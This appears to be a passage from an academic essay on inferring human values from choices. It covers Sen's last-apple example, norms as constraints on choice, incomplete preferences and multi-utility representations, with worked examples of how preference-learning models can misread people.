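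In 2017, Shari Liu and colleagues showed ten-month-old infants an animated character that would jump a higher barrier to reach one target than to reach another. When the character could later choose freely between the two, the infants looked longer if it went to the target it had made less effort to reach. Psychologists treat longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have worked out which target the character valued more.

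Motives are harder to infer when a choice affects someone else. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) studied this with dictator games, in which one player chooses between two ways of paying herself and a passive second player. Participants predicted a player's choice, saw what she did, and then predicted her choice in the next game. Stanley and colleagues propose a Bayesian model in which an observer updates probabilities for combinations of motives, as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning does for reward functions. The motives include self-interest, altruism, envy (dislike of having less than the other player) and guilt (dislike of having more).

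Suppose a player can choose 4 each for herself and another player, or 5 for herself and 1 for the other, and she takes the equal split. If her own payoff has a weight of 1, altruism a weight of *a* and guilt a weight of *b*, and we ignore the model's other features, the equal split is worth 4 + 4*a* to her and the unequal one 5 + *a* − 4*b*. She prefers the equal split if 3*a* + 4*b* exceeds 1, so either an altruism weight above 1/3 or a guilt weight above 1/4 would be enough to explain her choice. A different game can separate the two motives. If she can choose 3 for each player, or 3 for herself and 5 for the other, altruism favours the second option, while guilt gives her no reason to prefer either.

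The model matched participants' predictions better than non-Bayesian alternatives and over 15,000 models that sorted players into fixed types. This is good evidence that people gradually revise their views of others' motives as they see more choices. Participants started out rightly expecting self-interest to dominate, but they also expected envy to be stronger than guilt, when guilt was stronger in the players' actual choices.

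The researchers can also infer only the motives they include in the utility function. Stanley and colleagues warn that if the function has no term for altruism, concern for others will appear in the results as a dislike of inequality. They designed the games to exclude reputation, reciprocity and strategy, which are often hard to rule out in ordinary life.

### Inferring one value from another

Even a skilled observer will see only a small fraction of the choices that matter to a person. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had to run away from one, so his behaviour provides no direct evidence of this value. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want one either, because a scorpion threatens health and he has good reason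 to think the cousin values health.

De Font-Reaulx argues that many values are connected in this way, because people value some things as means to others. In his formula, an outcome's value to a person is the value she places on it for its own sake plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values. His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose she rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes vaccination cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Her expected loss falls from 20 to 5, so vaccination is worth 15 to her even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing to her.

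The inference also works in reverse. An observer who sees Miriam get vaccinated, and knows what she believes about vaccines, can infer that she wants to avoid the flu and predict that she will want other ways to prevent it. A utility function would record that she prefers being vaccinated, but not why. De Font-Reaulx warns that an inverse reinforcement learning system might infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. It would then have no basis for inferring how she feels about the flu, much as Sotala's machine had no access to the reasons behind the old rule on airspace.

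De Font-Reaulx hopes this structure will let machines predict people's attitudes to catastrophes that have never happened. This is reasonable for catastrophes that would destroy nearly everything people care about, but the method can only extend values that the learner already has. For example, a man's wish to avoid the flu doesn't show how much he values honesty for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx also says readers may replace "value" with "desire" or "preference", so his argument is about predicting unobserved preferences. He leaves open whether a machine should help someone smoke if she wants to only because she wrongly believes that smoking is harmless.

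### Economics without psychology

Some economists think they can do without any account of motives. *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, responded to colleagues who wanted to rebuild economics on psychology and brain research. It argued that economic models are about choices, not the brain, so discoveries about the brain cannot refute them. Econlib (2006) likens this to saying that a study of cats could not disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but criticises Gul and Pesendorfer for treating economics almost as a separate subject by definition. Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) notes that they accepted that psychology could be useful to economists. *How mindless is standard economics really?*, a reply to Gul and Pesendorfer, argues that standard economics itself has content that no general choice procedure can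 reveal.

Gul and Pesendorfer use "welfare" as a technical term in economics, under which an option is better for someone's welfare if she would choose it. They did not claim to have discovered what people value. If a man shops online every night and regrets it every morning, economists using this definition would record the purchases and take no position on the regret. The definition therefore gives no reason to treat the purchases as his values.

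Johanna Thoma's defence is more modest. Most philosophers of economics reject the view that preferences are choices, partly because of Hausman's objection that choices depend on beliefs. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need to know something about people's beliefs, but only to describe the options. Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. On Thoma's approach, an economist should record that he chose what he took to be avocado. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, sets out Thoma's two rules. The description of an option must fit the person's beliefs, and it must include any feature the person perceives that would change their choice. A preference is then still only a pattern in the person's choices between options described this way.

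The advantage, Thoma (2021) argues in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, is that the same theory covers choices made from habit, impulse, obligation or careful calculation. She imagines drinking coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A consistent ranking that represents both choices has to put coffee above tea on ordinary mornings and below it before important meetings. Thoma doubts that people usually have such detailed rankings in mind. A liking for coffee and a wish to stay calm explain the choices, and an observer has to infer both from their pattern.

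Thoma defends revealed preference without claiming that people's values are only their revealed preferences. In *Reply to Hausman* (2024), she adds that the best answers usually involve broader mental states than the preferences in the theory, and partial evaluations instead of total ones. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020), Vredenburgh addresses a different objection, that a preference which is only a pattern of choices cannot cause any of them. She replies that bringing many choices under one pattern can explain them without citing a cause.

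Beck replies to Thoma that an observer cannot tell which features belong in the description without knowing which ones matter to the person, and knowing that already means knowing something about her motives. He also imagines someone who observes the coffee drinker only on days without important meetings. A ranking that always puts coffee above tea would fit everything this observer has seen but be wrong about what produces her choices. A machine that relied on this ranking would bring her coffee before a meeting, when she wants tea.

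## The last apple in the bowl and the force of norms

Thoma's coffee drinker seems inconsistent until an observer learns about her meetings. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1993) uses the example of a dinner guest to make a more general point. When the fruit basket reaches her, it has one apple left. She would like the apple, but it would be rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If there were two apples, she would take one.

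Let x be taking nothing, y taking the apple and z taking the second apple, and let C(S) be what she chooses from a set of options S. Her choices are then:

C({x, y}) = {x}

C({x, y, z}) = {y}

Her choices violate the weak axiom. With one apple in the basket, she chose x when she could have had y, so under the axiom she should never choose y when x is available. But with two apples in the basket, she chooses y even though x is still available.

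She also breaks a weaker condition, which Sen called α and others name after Herman Chernoff. It requires that an option chosen from a large set also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it, just as the world chess champion must be the best player in her own country. She chooses the apple y when x and z are also available, but chooses x over y once z has gone. Kenneth Arrow's stricter axiom requires that when a menu shrinks and some of the chosen options remain, the person chooses exactly those. She breaks this too, because y was still available and she didn't take it.

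No ranking of x, y and z could produce both choices. It would have to put taking nothing strictly above taking the apple to explain the choice from the one-apple basket, but put taking the apple at least as high as taking nothing to explain the choice from the two-apple basket.

Yet nobody who knows about table manners would think the guest was confused. Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. Passing the tests doesn't show that someone is choosing sensibly either. Sen pointed out in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) that a person could, with perfect consistency, do the exact opposite of what would achieve her aims.

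### Redescribing the options

The standard reply is that Sen described the options badly. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, and the guest cares about the difference. Suppose she ranks taking an apple and leaving another in the bowl first, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third. Both of her choices follow from this ranking.

This treatment easily resolves some apparent inconsistencies. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a restaurant customer who orders fish when the menu offers only fish and steak, then switches to steak when the waiter mentions that there are also frog's legs and snails. He wants neither of these, but he thinks only good restaurants serve them, and only good restaurants cook steak properly. Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to him, a bad one 0 and the fish 6. If he starts with a 50% chance of a good steak, ordering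 steak has an expected value of 5, so he prefers the fish. If the news raises the chance to 80%, the expected value rises to 8 and he prefers the steak, even though his tastes haven't changed.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish the guest's case from the customer's. "The last apple" makes sense only in relation to the rest of the basket, whereas the quality of a steak can be described without mentioning what else the kitchen serves. They call the customer's case menu-dependent information and the guest's a menu-dependent criterion.

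Once an option's description can mention the menu, it is hard to decide how much of the menu to include. At one extreme, every description includes the whole menu, so an apple from a basket of two apples and ten pears is a different option from an apple from a basket of two apples and nine pears. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that no choices can then break the consistency conditions, because no option appears on two menus. Someone who took an apple only when the number of apples was prime would satisfy the conditions, as would the polite guest. A ranking that fitted either person's past choices would not predict what they would take from a new basket.

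The alternative is to allow only some distinctions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues represent these with a relation that specifies, for each option, which menus make no relevant difference to choosing it. If no menu makes a difference, the result is the ordinary theory, which the guest violates, while if every menu does, the theory rules out no choices. The useful cases lie in between, but someone who already knows which norms the guest cares about has to supply the relation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore think redescription supports Sen's conclusion instead of answering it. *Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (Jullien, 2013) quotes Sen as saying that defining alternatives by what they mean to the chooser would generally be "quite hopeless" for establishing consistency between menus.

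In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a principled limit on how finely to distinguish outcomes. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a circle unless staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering counts as a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice is plausibly a good reason to care which trip Maurice turned down. Leaving an apple for the next guest is also a good reason to distinguish outcomes, but it is hard to think of a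 good reason to care whether the number of apples is prime.

Broome's rule keeps the consistency conditions from becoming empty, but somebody has to judge which concerns are rational. Thoma's rule avoids this judgment by including any feature that the person perceives and that would change her choice. It would accommodate the lover of prime numbers and a man who refuses certain foods under a religious rule that baffles observers. This is an important advantage for value learning, because a designer who followed Broome and misjudged the religious rule would build a machine that treated the man's devotion as error. But as Beck objected, Thoma's rule requires the observer to already know what moves the person.

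### Norms as limits on choice

*Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) distinguishes two ways to explain the guest's behaviour. In the first, her preferences are menu-dependent, so with one apple in the basket she prefers taking nothing to taking the apple. In the second, she always prefers the apple but limits herself to the options she considers permissible, then picks one that no other permissible option beats. With one apple in the basket, the only permissible option is to take nothing.

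Both accounts predict the same behaviour at the table, but they differ about what she wants. Sen gives the example of someone who arrives at a garden party and spots the most comfortable chair. He would be delighted if the host put him in it, but he will not rush to claim it himself. A machine that inferred from his behaviour that he disliked the chair would steer him away from a seat he would have enjoyed.

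Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, developed the idea of a constraint into a full theory. They represent a norm as a list, N, of pairs, each containing a menu and an option that the norm forbids choosing from that menu. For the guest, the list has one entry, ({x, y}, y). A ranking then explains her choices if, on every menu, she chooses exactly the permitted options that rank at least as high as every other permitted option.

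In Bossert and Suzumura's theory, leaving the last apple shows nothing about whether she ranks the apple above taking nothing, because the norm permitted only one option. In the ordinary theory, it would show that she ranks taking nothing higher. When there are two apples, the norm permits every option, so taking y shows that she ranks it at least as high as x and z. A ranking of y, then z, then x fits her choices from both baskets. Bossert and Suzumura prove which patterns of choice can come from a ranking constrained by a norm, using revealed preference conditions adjusted for that norm. If N is empty, their theory becomes the ordinary one.

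Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner had earlier proposed building manners into the rule of choice. In their model, the guest takes her second-best option whenever a single option is best. Bossert and Suzumura point out that this rule has an odd result when the basket holds one apple and one orange. A guest who prefers apples would have to take the orange, even if everyone else at the table wants it. The list N avoids this problem because it need not depend on the guest's tastes.

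But the list is so flexible that the dilemma about redescription returns. Bossert and Suzumura let a norm come from anywhere and require only that it leave at least one option open on every menu. For any record of choices, an analyst could write a norm that forbade everything the person did not choose, and a ranking that treated all options as equal would then explain the record perfectly. The theory therefore has content only if the analyst knows the norm from a source other than the choices.

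Bhattacharyya and colleagues also object that the theory assumes people never break a norm. A man who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years might take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear. Other concerns about the menu can affect a choice without forbidding any option. Suppose an arbitrator divides 10 units of benefit equally between Ann and Ben, then learns that Ann could never have received more than 5. The equal split gives Ann her maximum but leaves Ben 5 short of his. Weighing Ann's shortfall against Ben's, the arbitrator might instead award Ann 4 and Ben 6, even though no rule forbids the equal split.

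### Commitment

Sen's worry about norms goes back to *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977), where he complained that economists expect a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. He wrote that a person who has no use for the distinctions between these "must be a bit of a fool".

Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes a woman feel ill and she acts to stop it, she acts at least partly from sympathy, because knowing about it reduces her own welfare. If the news leaves her feeling no worse off, but she acts because she thinks torture is wrong, she acts from commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose something they expect to be worse for them than another available option, so their choices are not a reliable guide to their welfare.

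Sen illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. A invites B to choose, and B takes the large apple. When A complains, B asks which he would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," says A, and B replies that A has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. B would be right if A would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because then A would have been happier with it. A's anger suggests that he wanted the large one and would have given it up out of fairness.

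Commitment can also help people get what they want. Suppose two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own earnings both defect and earn 1 each. If both follow a moral rule of cooperating, they earn 3 each. They act *as if* they ranked mutual cooperation above exploiting the other player, although their own tastes favor the 4. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, notes that Sen's account of commitment closely resembles this idea of acting on an as-if ranking. A learner trained only on the players' cooperation could easily mistake the as-if ranking for their tastes.

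Hausman thinks Sen has misdescribed the conflict. He treats preferences as total comparative evaluations, so a person's commitments already count towards them. On this view, the polite guest likes apples but also cares about manners, and all things considered she prefers to leave the last one. She is not acting against her preferences. Hausman agrees that sympathy, commitment and self-interest are different, but he would use these distinctions to explain how people form preferences, without adding anything that competes with preference.

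Hausman's proposal has advantages as a definition of "preference". It handles the man with the mango, whose liking for the fruit outweighs his manners, better than a list of forbidden choices does. Boy A doesn't refute it either, because he might rank receiving the large apple from B first, taking the small one himself second, and watching B grab the large one last, and his anger fits that ranking. But the ranking fits only because its options record who chose as well as who got which apple. Hausman's reply shows that commitments can be expressed as preferences if the options are described in enough detail. It doesn't show how an observer could learn that description from choices, and a total ranking doesn't indicate which parts of it come from taste and which from commitment.

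### Options in which the norm is visible

Suppose a machine observes the polite guest at 100 dinners. At 50 of them, the basket holds one apple when it reaches her, and she always leaves it. At the other 50 it holds two, and she always takes one. The machine fits a Boltzmann choice model with β set to 1, a utility of 0 for taking nothing and the same unknown utility for every apple. The best fit gives an apple a utility of about −0.35, which implies that the guest mildly dislikes apples. The model predicts that she will take the last apple 41% of the time and one of a pair 59% of the time, when the true figures are 0% and 100%. More dinners of the same kind would not help, because the model cannot represent the difference between the two baskets.

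If the options record whether the apple is the last one, the same machine can fit every dinner. But "the last apple" is only one description of what the guest avoids. In the version of Sen's example that Bhattacharyya and colleagues use, the norm is against taking the only fruit of its kind, so a polite person leaves a lone apple even when there are several pears. She might also be leaving the last piece of fruit of any sort. Assuming she would otherwise want the fruit in question, the three norms predict the following:

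| The guest's norm | Does she take the only fruit in the basket, an apple? | Does she take the one apple among several pears? | Does she take the one pear among several apples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave the last apple** | No | No | Yes |
| **Leave the only fruit of its kind** | No | No | No |
| **Leave the last piece of fruit** | No | Yes | Yes |

A machine trained only on baskets of apples could not distinguish these norms. Adding baskets of mixed fruit would let it do so, but only if its descriptions included the other fruit.

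The designer could instead record everything and let the machine learn which details matter. If a basket can hold up to five apples and five pears, 30 mixtures contain at least one apple. A machine that treated an apple from each mixture as a separate option would have to learn 30 utilities, and seeing the guest leave the only apple among three pears would not help it predict what she would do with four pears. If the description recorded only whether the apple was the last of its kind, the machine would have to learn two utilities. A machine can also search for useful groupings, but it then needs a bias toward simple or familiar ones, and that bias fills the role that Bhattacharyya and colleagues give to a theorist who knows the norm.

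Even a complete record of the basket would not be enough. Jullien imagines a party guest called Mike who takes an apple when two are left but declines the last one unless the host hands it to him. If a drunk guest holds out the last apple and shouts "to hell with good manners", Mike is embarrassed and refuses it. In all three cases with one apple left, the menu is that apple or nothing, so a description of the menu alone would make Mike look inconsistent. The machine would also need to know who offered the apple and what they said. Sen's 1997 paper adds a case in which it matters how the menu came about. A man may choose the government's newspaper when others are on sale, but refuse to read it once the government has banned the rest.

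Bhattacharyya and colleagues doubt that such a list could be complete. When someone's choices look inconsistent, she may have chosen badly, or the observer may have left out something she cares about. The observer cannot be sure which, because a person could have any number of concerns. A machine designed as if its descriptions were complete will treat every norm it cannot represent as noise or bad judgment. It would be safer to assign some probability to a missing feature, especially when the apparent mistakes follow a pattern, as the guest's do whenever one apple is left.

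The level of description also determines how far a norm extends to new situations. If the machine's vocabulary includes "last apple" but nothing more general, it can learn to leave the apple and still hand its owner the last biscuit. To avoid that, it needs a description such as "the last of something that other people may want". That description applies to the last biscuit and the only free seat on a crowded bus, but not to the last apple in the owner's kitchen when she lives alone, which she can eat without offending anyone.

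## Two careers that cannot be ranked

The polite guest has a definite view about every basket of fruit, and the machine has to describe the baskets as she sees them. A better description does not help when the person has no definite view. Suppose Ines can train as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. She has thought about it for months and knows people in both professions, and she judges neither career better. Then the law firm raises its offer by $1,000 a year. She would take the better-paid law job over the original one, but she still doesn't judge it better than music. This suggests that she didn't think the two careers equally good, because if she had, the raise would have made law the better choice.

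That rules out equality. If law and music were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than music, including the better-paid job. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. If it works, "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not cover every case, and Ines's preferences are incomplete, meaning they leave some pairs of options unranked.

Completeness is the first condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so without it no single utility function represents her preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that dropping it might be more realistic. Robert Aumann, who worked out a utility theory without it in 1962, doubted that even an ideally rational person must satisfy it.

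### Why a raise might settle nothing

The argument moves from "Ines judges neither career better" to "neither career is better". Philosophers disagree about that step and about what follows from it.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), accepts this conclusion. He would call the two careers incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Ines's reasons do not settle the choice, and she makes no mistake whichever career she picks. Raz also thought that some values depend on people's refusal to compare them. Someone who would consider selling a friendship at the right price has not understood friendship, but a person who refuses to sell need not think that a friend is worth more than any sum of money.

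In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argues that such careers can be compared. Her own example uses Mozart, Michelangelo and a talentless painter, but the same argument can be made about law and music. A good law career is plainly better than the career of a clarinettist who can barely play. The clarinettist's career could be improved in small steps until it is the one Ines could have. Chang holds that one small step cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so law and music must still be comparable at the end. Since neither is better and they are not equal, they must stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Critics reply that the argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Chang thinks the two arguments differ, but the resemblance gives some reason to doubt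 hers.

John Broome draws the opposite lesson from such sequences. As the law salary rises from nothing to millions, music is better at first and law is better by the end, with a zone in between where neither claim seems right. Broome argued in 1997 that "law is better" is vague throughout this zone, as "bald" is vague for a man with a little hair. He rejects the more natural view that the zone is a real gap, where neither career is better, with fuzzy edges. At a fuzzy upper edge, it would be false that music is better but not quite false that law is. Broome thinks this difference is enough to make law better, so the edge cannot be fuzzy, and an edge sharp to the dollar would be hard to believe. The weak point is the principle that such a difference is enough, which many philosophers reject. If Broome is right, the small-improvement argument fails because "neither career is better" is not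 true, even though it is also not true of either career that it is better.

The simplest explanation is that one career really is better for Ines and she can't tell which, just as someone may be unable to tell which of two distant mountains is higher, even after learning that one has gained a metre. This must often be true of career choices. The explanation is less convincing for a woman who has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds neither nicer, although she would prefer a slightly more fragrant cup of the same coffee. Chang uses a case like this because it is hard to say what the woman doesn't know.

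Uncertainty about how each career would turn out can explain Ines's lack of a preference only if she cannot settle on definite probabilities or cannot work out what they imply. Suppose she can assign the probabilities and calculate each career's expected value. The raise improves law however it turns out, so it increases law's expected value. If the two careers had the same expected value before the raise, law is now ahead, and if they did not, she should have had a preference already.

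### A learner that has to rank everything

A machine that learns from choices has no access to this reasoning. Suppose Ines, or many people just like her, must choose between each pair of options 100 times. She picks law over music half the time, better-paid law over music half the time, and better-paid law over ordinary law 95% of the time.

Under the Boltzmann choice model, a 50:50 split means equal utilities. The first two results therefore give all three options the same utility, but the third makes the better-paid law job's utility about 2.9 higher than the ordinary one's (the natural logarithm of 95/5, with β at 1). No set of utilities fits all three results. Maximum likelihood, which picks the utilities that make the observed choices most probable, gives a compromise of about −0.66 for law, 0 for music and 0.66 for better-paid law.

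| Pair | Observed | Predicted by the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Law chosen over music** | 50% | 34% |
| **Better-paid law chosen over music** | 50% | 66% |
| **Better-paid law chosen over law** | 95% | 79% |

The model is wrong about every pair, but its total for each option is correct. Ines chose law 55 times, 50 against music and 5 against better-paid law. The model also predicts 55, but splits them 34 and 21. The totals for music and better-paid law match too, at 100 and 145, so an engineer who checked only how often each option won would not notice the errors. More data in the same proportions would not change the estimates. A machine that acted on them would recommend music over law at the old salary and law over music at the new one, even though Ines says the extra $1,000 does not decide between the two careers.

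The 50:50 splits are also a convenient assumption, because incomplete preferences don't imply any particular frequency of choices. If Ines always said "music" because it was the first word on the form, her choices would look like a firm preference and the model would fit them well.

### Changing moods

Someone with a complete ranking could also produce the three frequencies, so they don't establish that a pair is unranked. Suppose Ines wakes up in a musical mood on half her mornings and prefers music to either law job. On the other half she prefers either law job to music. In both moods she prefers better-paid law to ordinary law, and in any choice she has a 5% chance of picking the wrong option by accident. She then chooses better-paid law over ordinary law 95% of the time, and she chooses each law job over music with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5.

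The standard Boltzmann model can't reproduce this because, as a model of changing tastes, it gives each option an independent shock. But a mood that favours one law job also favours the other, so the shocks are correlated. Economic models that allow for this correlation fit all three frequencies without leaving any pair unranked.

The right response to Ines depends on which account is true. If her ranking changes with her mood, a machine could ask how she feels today, or look for the mood in which she makes decisions she later stands by. If she has no ranking, waiting for a different mood won't reveal one. Asking her the same question several times in one morning might help tell the two accounts apart, since her answers should stay the same while a mood lasts. But people who have no preference may also repeat their first answer to avoid looking foolish.

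### Looking for gaps in behaviour

*Indifference or Indecisiveness?*, by Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok (2006), shows how incomplete preferences should appear in an ideal record of choices, one that lists every option a person would be willing to take from each menu. Offered law and music, Ines would take either. If better-paid law were added, she would take that or music, but never ordinary law. This pattern breaks Arrow's condition, which requires that when a menu shrinks and some of the acceptable options remain, those and no others are still acceptable. Removing better-paid law should therefore leave music as the only acceptable option, but Ines would accept ordinary law as well.

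Eliaz and Ok replace the usual axiom with a weaker one, under which an option must be acceptable unless the person's choices reveal it to be inferior to something she does accept. Ines finds ordinary law acceptable alongside music but not alongside the better-paid job, so her choices satisfy the new axiom. Eliaz and Ok prove that such choices can come from an incomplete ranking. To tell indifference from indecision, they substitute one option for the other. If Ines were indifferent between law and music, each would fare the same against any third option. She prefers the better-paid job to law but not to music, so she must be undecided. This is difficult to apply in practice because people take one option at a time, and nobody sees which others they would have accepted.

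Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, built an experiment that works much like the small-improvement argument. Students in Maastricht chose between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if they drew their own colour. A colleague had filled one urn in secret. The students knew the contents of the other, which went from 100 winning balls to none in steps of five over 21 questions. On every question they could also say they were indifferent, and a fair random device then chose for them.

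Someone who values the secret urn the same as some definite chance of winning should use that third option at most once, because five more winning balls would break the tie. Cettolin and Riedl dropped 20 of their 55 participants for choices such as turning down a certain win. Of the other 35, 48% used the option at least twice, mostly on consecutive questions. In a new group offered a sure €7.50 instead of the secret urn, only about 10% used it at least twice. Carelessness about small differences should have affected the new group too, so it explains the first result poorly.

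A third group could win €20 from the secret urn. Suppose a student thinks her chance of winning with that urn is between 33% and 47%. With a smaller prize, she cannot rank it against a known urn with 35, 40 or 45 winning balls. With the €20 prize, that range should rise to between 45 and 60 winning balls if she values money in proportion to the amount. The students' use of the third option moved in that direction.

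But some people may like the coin toss because it halves their exposure to an urn they distrust, and a person with complete preferences can want that too. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added a task to distinguish this motive from incomplete preferences. Among the participants who showed the pattern, about half behaved as incomplete preferences predict and about a third behaved like people who want to randomise. The rest fitted both descriptions. So the share of people with a detectable gap in their preferences is probably closer to a quarter than a half, at least with urns.

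Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, avoided the coin toss by asking people outright. They had 639 Americans compare gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was, while another paid $9 and $11 respectively. Participants could rank one gamble higher, rank them the same, or say they didn't know. Their answers trained an algorithm that would later choose a gamble for them, and Nielsen and Rigotti told them it would ignore any question they marked "don't know". This gave people a reason to rank the pairs they could and leave out the rest.

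In Nielsen and Rigotti's study, 39% of participants answered "I don't know" at least once in 50 questions, though this answer made up only about 3% of all comparisons. They seemed to mean something different from a tie. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93% called it a tie and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Participants tended to declare ties when gambles were similar and to say they didn't know when gambles were dissimilar, as one would expect if people have trouble trading off unlike things.

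The experiment also tested whether the gaps came from not knowing the probabilities. Among people who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave new participants the exact probabilities, 37% still reported one. Most of the gaps therefore came from people's uncertainty about their own tastes, such as how much risk they wanted to bear, and few came from vague beliefs about how likely the verbs were.

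Participants also answered the same questions without the "don't know" option, some before the version that included it and others after. In 14% of the cases where they stated a definite preference with the option available, they chose the other gamble without it. These reversals were concentrated on the questions that other people had marked "don't know" (the correlations were about 0.8). If every reversal counts as evidence of an incomplete preference, 98% of the participants had incomplete preferences. That figure is too high to take at face value because, as Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge, random variation in choice would also produce reversals. Hard questions would produce both mistakes and real doubt.

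People also show hesitation by putting off a choice. In another experiment, described by Nielsen and Rigotti, 35% of people choosing between headsets chose to pay a small fee to decide later. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) concludes that incomplete but transitive preferences explain the choices of most participants who deferred better than ordinary utility maximisation does.

The evidence for gaps is good, but it comes mostly from choices about small sums of money, where gaps are rare. They may be more common in choices like Ines's. When a version of the gambling experiment left out information and made the payoffs needlessly complicated, 76% of people reported at least one gap. But difficulty calculating a payoff is a different problem from being unable to weigh playing the clarinet against a salary. Researchers also can't test for a gap by offering Ines the same two careers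 100 times.

### Trading down by accident

Economists have often treated gaps in preferences as a defect that a sensible person would repair. Suppose Ines holds the better-paid law offer. Someone proposes swapping it for the music place, and she agrees because she doesn't think music is worse. He then proposes swapping the music place for the original, lower-paid law offer, and she agrees for the same reason. She now has a law offer that pays $1,000 a year less than the one she started with.

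The stamp collector wanted every swap she paid for, but Ines has no reason to make either of these swaps. She just has no preference against them. If she knows both offers are coming, she can compare where they would leave her with where she started, and decline. If she doesn't, she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on replies like these when they argue that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory.

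The rule makes Ines's choices depend on her past. After giving up the better-paid job for music, she must refuse the original law job, although a woman who had started with the music place could accept it. Some decision theorists object that lost opportunities should not affect what it is rational to do now. But the rule never requires Ines to take something she thinks worse, so the threat of exploitation is a weak reason for her to invent a ranking. The rule does make her choices harder to interpret, because a machine that began observing her after the swap would record her refusing law to keep music and wrongly infer that she ranks music higher.

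### Several utility functions at once

An incomplete ranking needs a different kind of representation, and Aumann's work suggested one. Instead of a single utility function, use a set of them, U, and count one option as at least as good as another only when every function in the set agrees:

X is at least as good as Y if and only if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u in U

E[u(X)] is the expected utility of X according to u. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that a ranking of lotteries has such a representation if it meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions, with a suitable form of continuity. If the set contains only one utility function, the representation reduces to ordinary expected utility theory.

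Two functions are enough for Ines. The first gives music 10 and law 4, the second gives music 4 and law 10, and under both each extra $10,000 a year adds 1. The raise of $1,000 lifts law to 4.1 and 10.1. Both functions rank the law job with the raise above the one without it, but the first ranks both jobs below music and the second ranks both above it, which matches what she says. The two functions also predict where her indecision ends. A raise of more than $60,000 would put law ahead under both, and a pay cut of more than $60,000 would put it behind under both. A learner could look for those limits by varying the salary, if it let her decline to answer. If it forced her to answer, it could not find them without a further assumption about how she chooses when she is undecided.

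Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations of this general type, including vectors with a separate entry for each value and utilities that are intervals. Intervals can lose information about Ines's preferences. Law's utility would run from 4 to 10 and the better-paid job's from 4.1 to 10.1. A machine that ranked options only when their intervals did not overlap could not tell that she prefers more money for the same work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose modelling a decision in stages. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values, then trades these evaluations off against one another as far as she can, and then acts, even if some pairs of options are still unranked. On this model, Ines's eventual choice of music would be evidence about the last stage, and a learner would not have to conclude that she judged music to be better.

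So a preference ordering can express Ines's values if it may leave some pairs of options unranked, but assigning one number to each option cannot. Forced choices between the options are poor evidence of which pairs are unranked, but a learner can find some of them if it accepts "I don't know" as an answer.

The set of functions still doesn't show why the gap exists. For Raz, the two functions could represent values with no common scale. For Broome, they could be two acceptable ways of making "better" precise. If Ines is merely ignorant, one may be her true utility function and the other a mistake, and a machine might reasonably average them, as Dewey's would. With equal weights, music and the original law job both score 7 and the better-paid job scores 7.1, so the machine would send Ines to the law firm. Even a one-dollar raise would be enough to break the tie. If Raz is right, the average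 doesn't represent anything about Ines, and the machine should tell her what each career offers and leave the choice to her.

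## A promise that the present state does not record

Ines can avoid trading down only if she remembers what she has given up. Many ordinary values also depend on the past. Two people in identical situations today can owe different apologies, repayments or favours because of what happened earlier. Most algorithms that learn from choices over time make the Markov assumption, so they leave out this dependence on the past.

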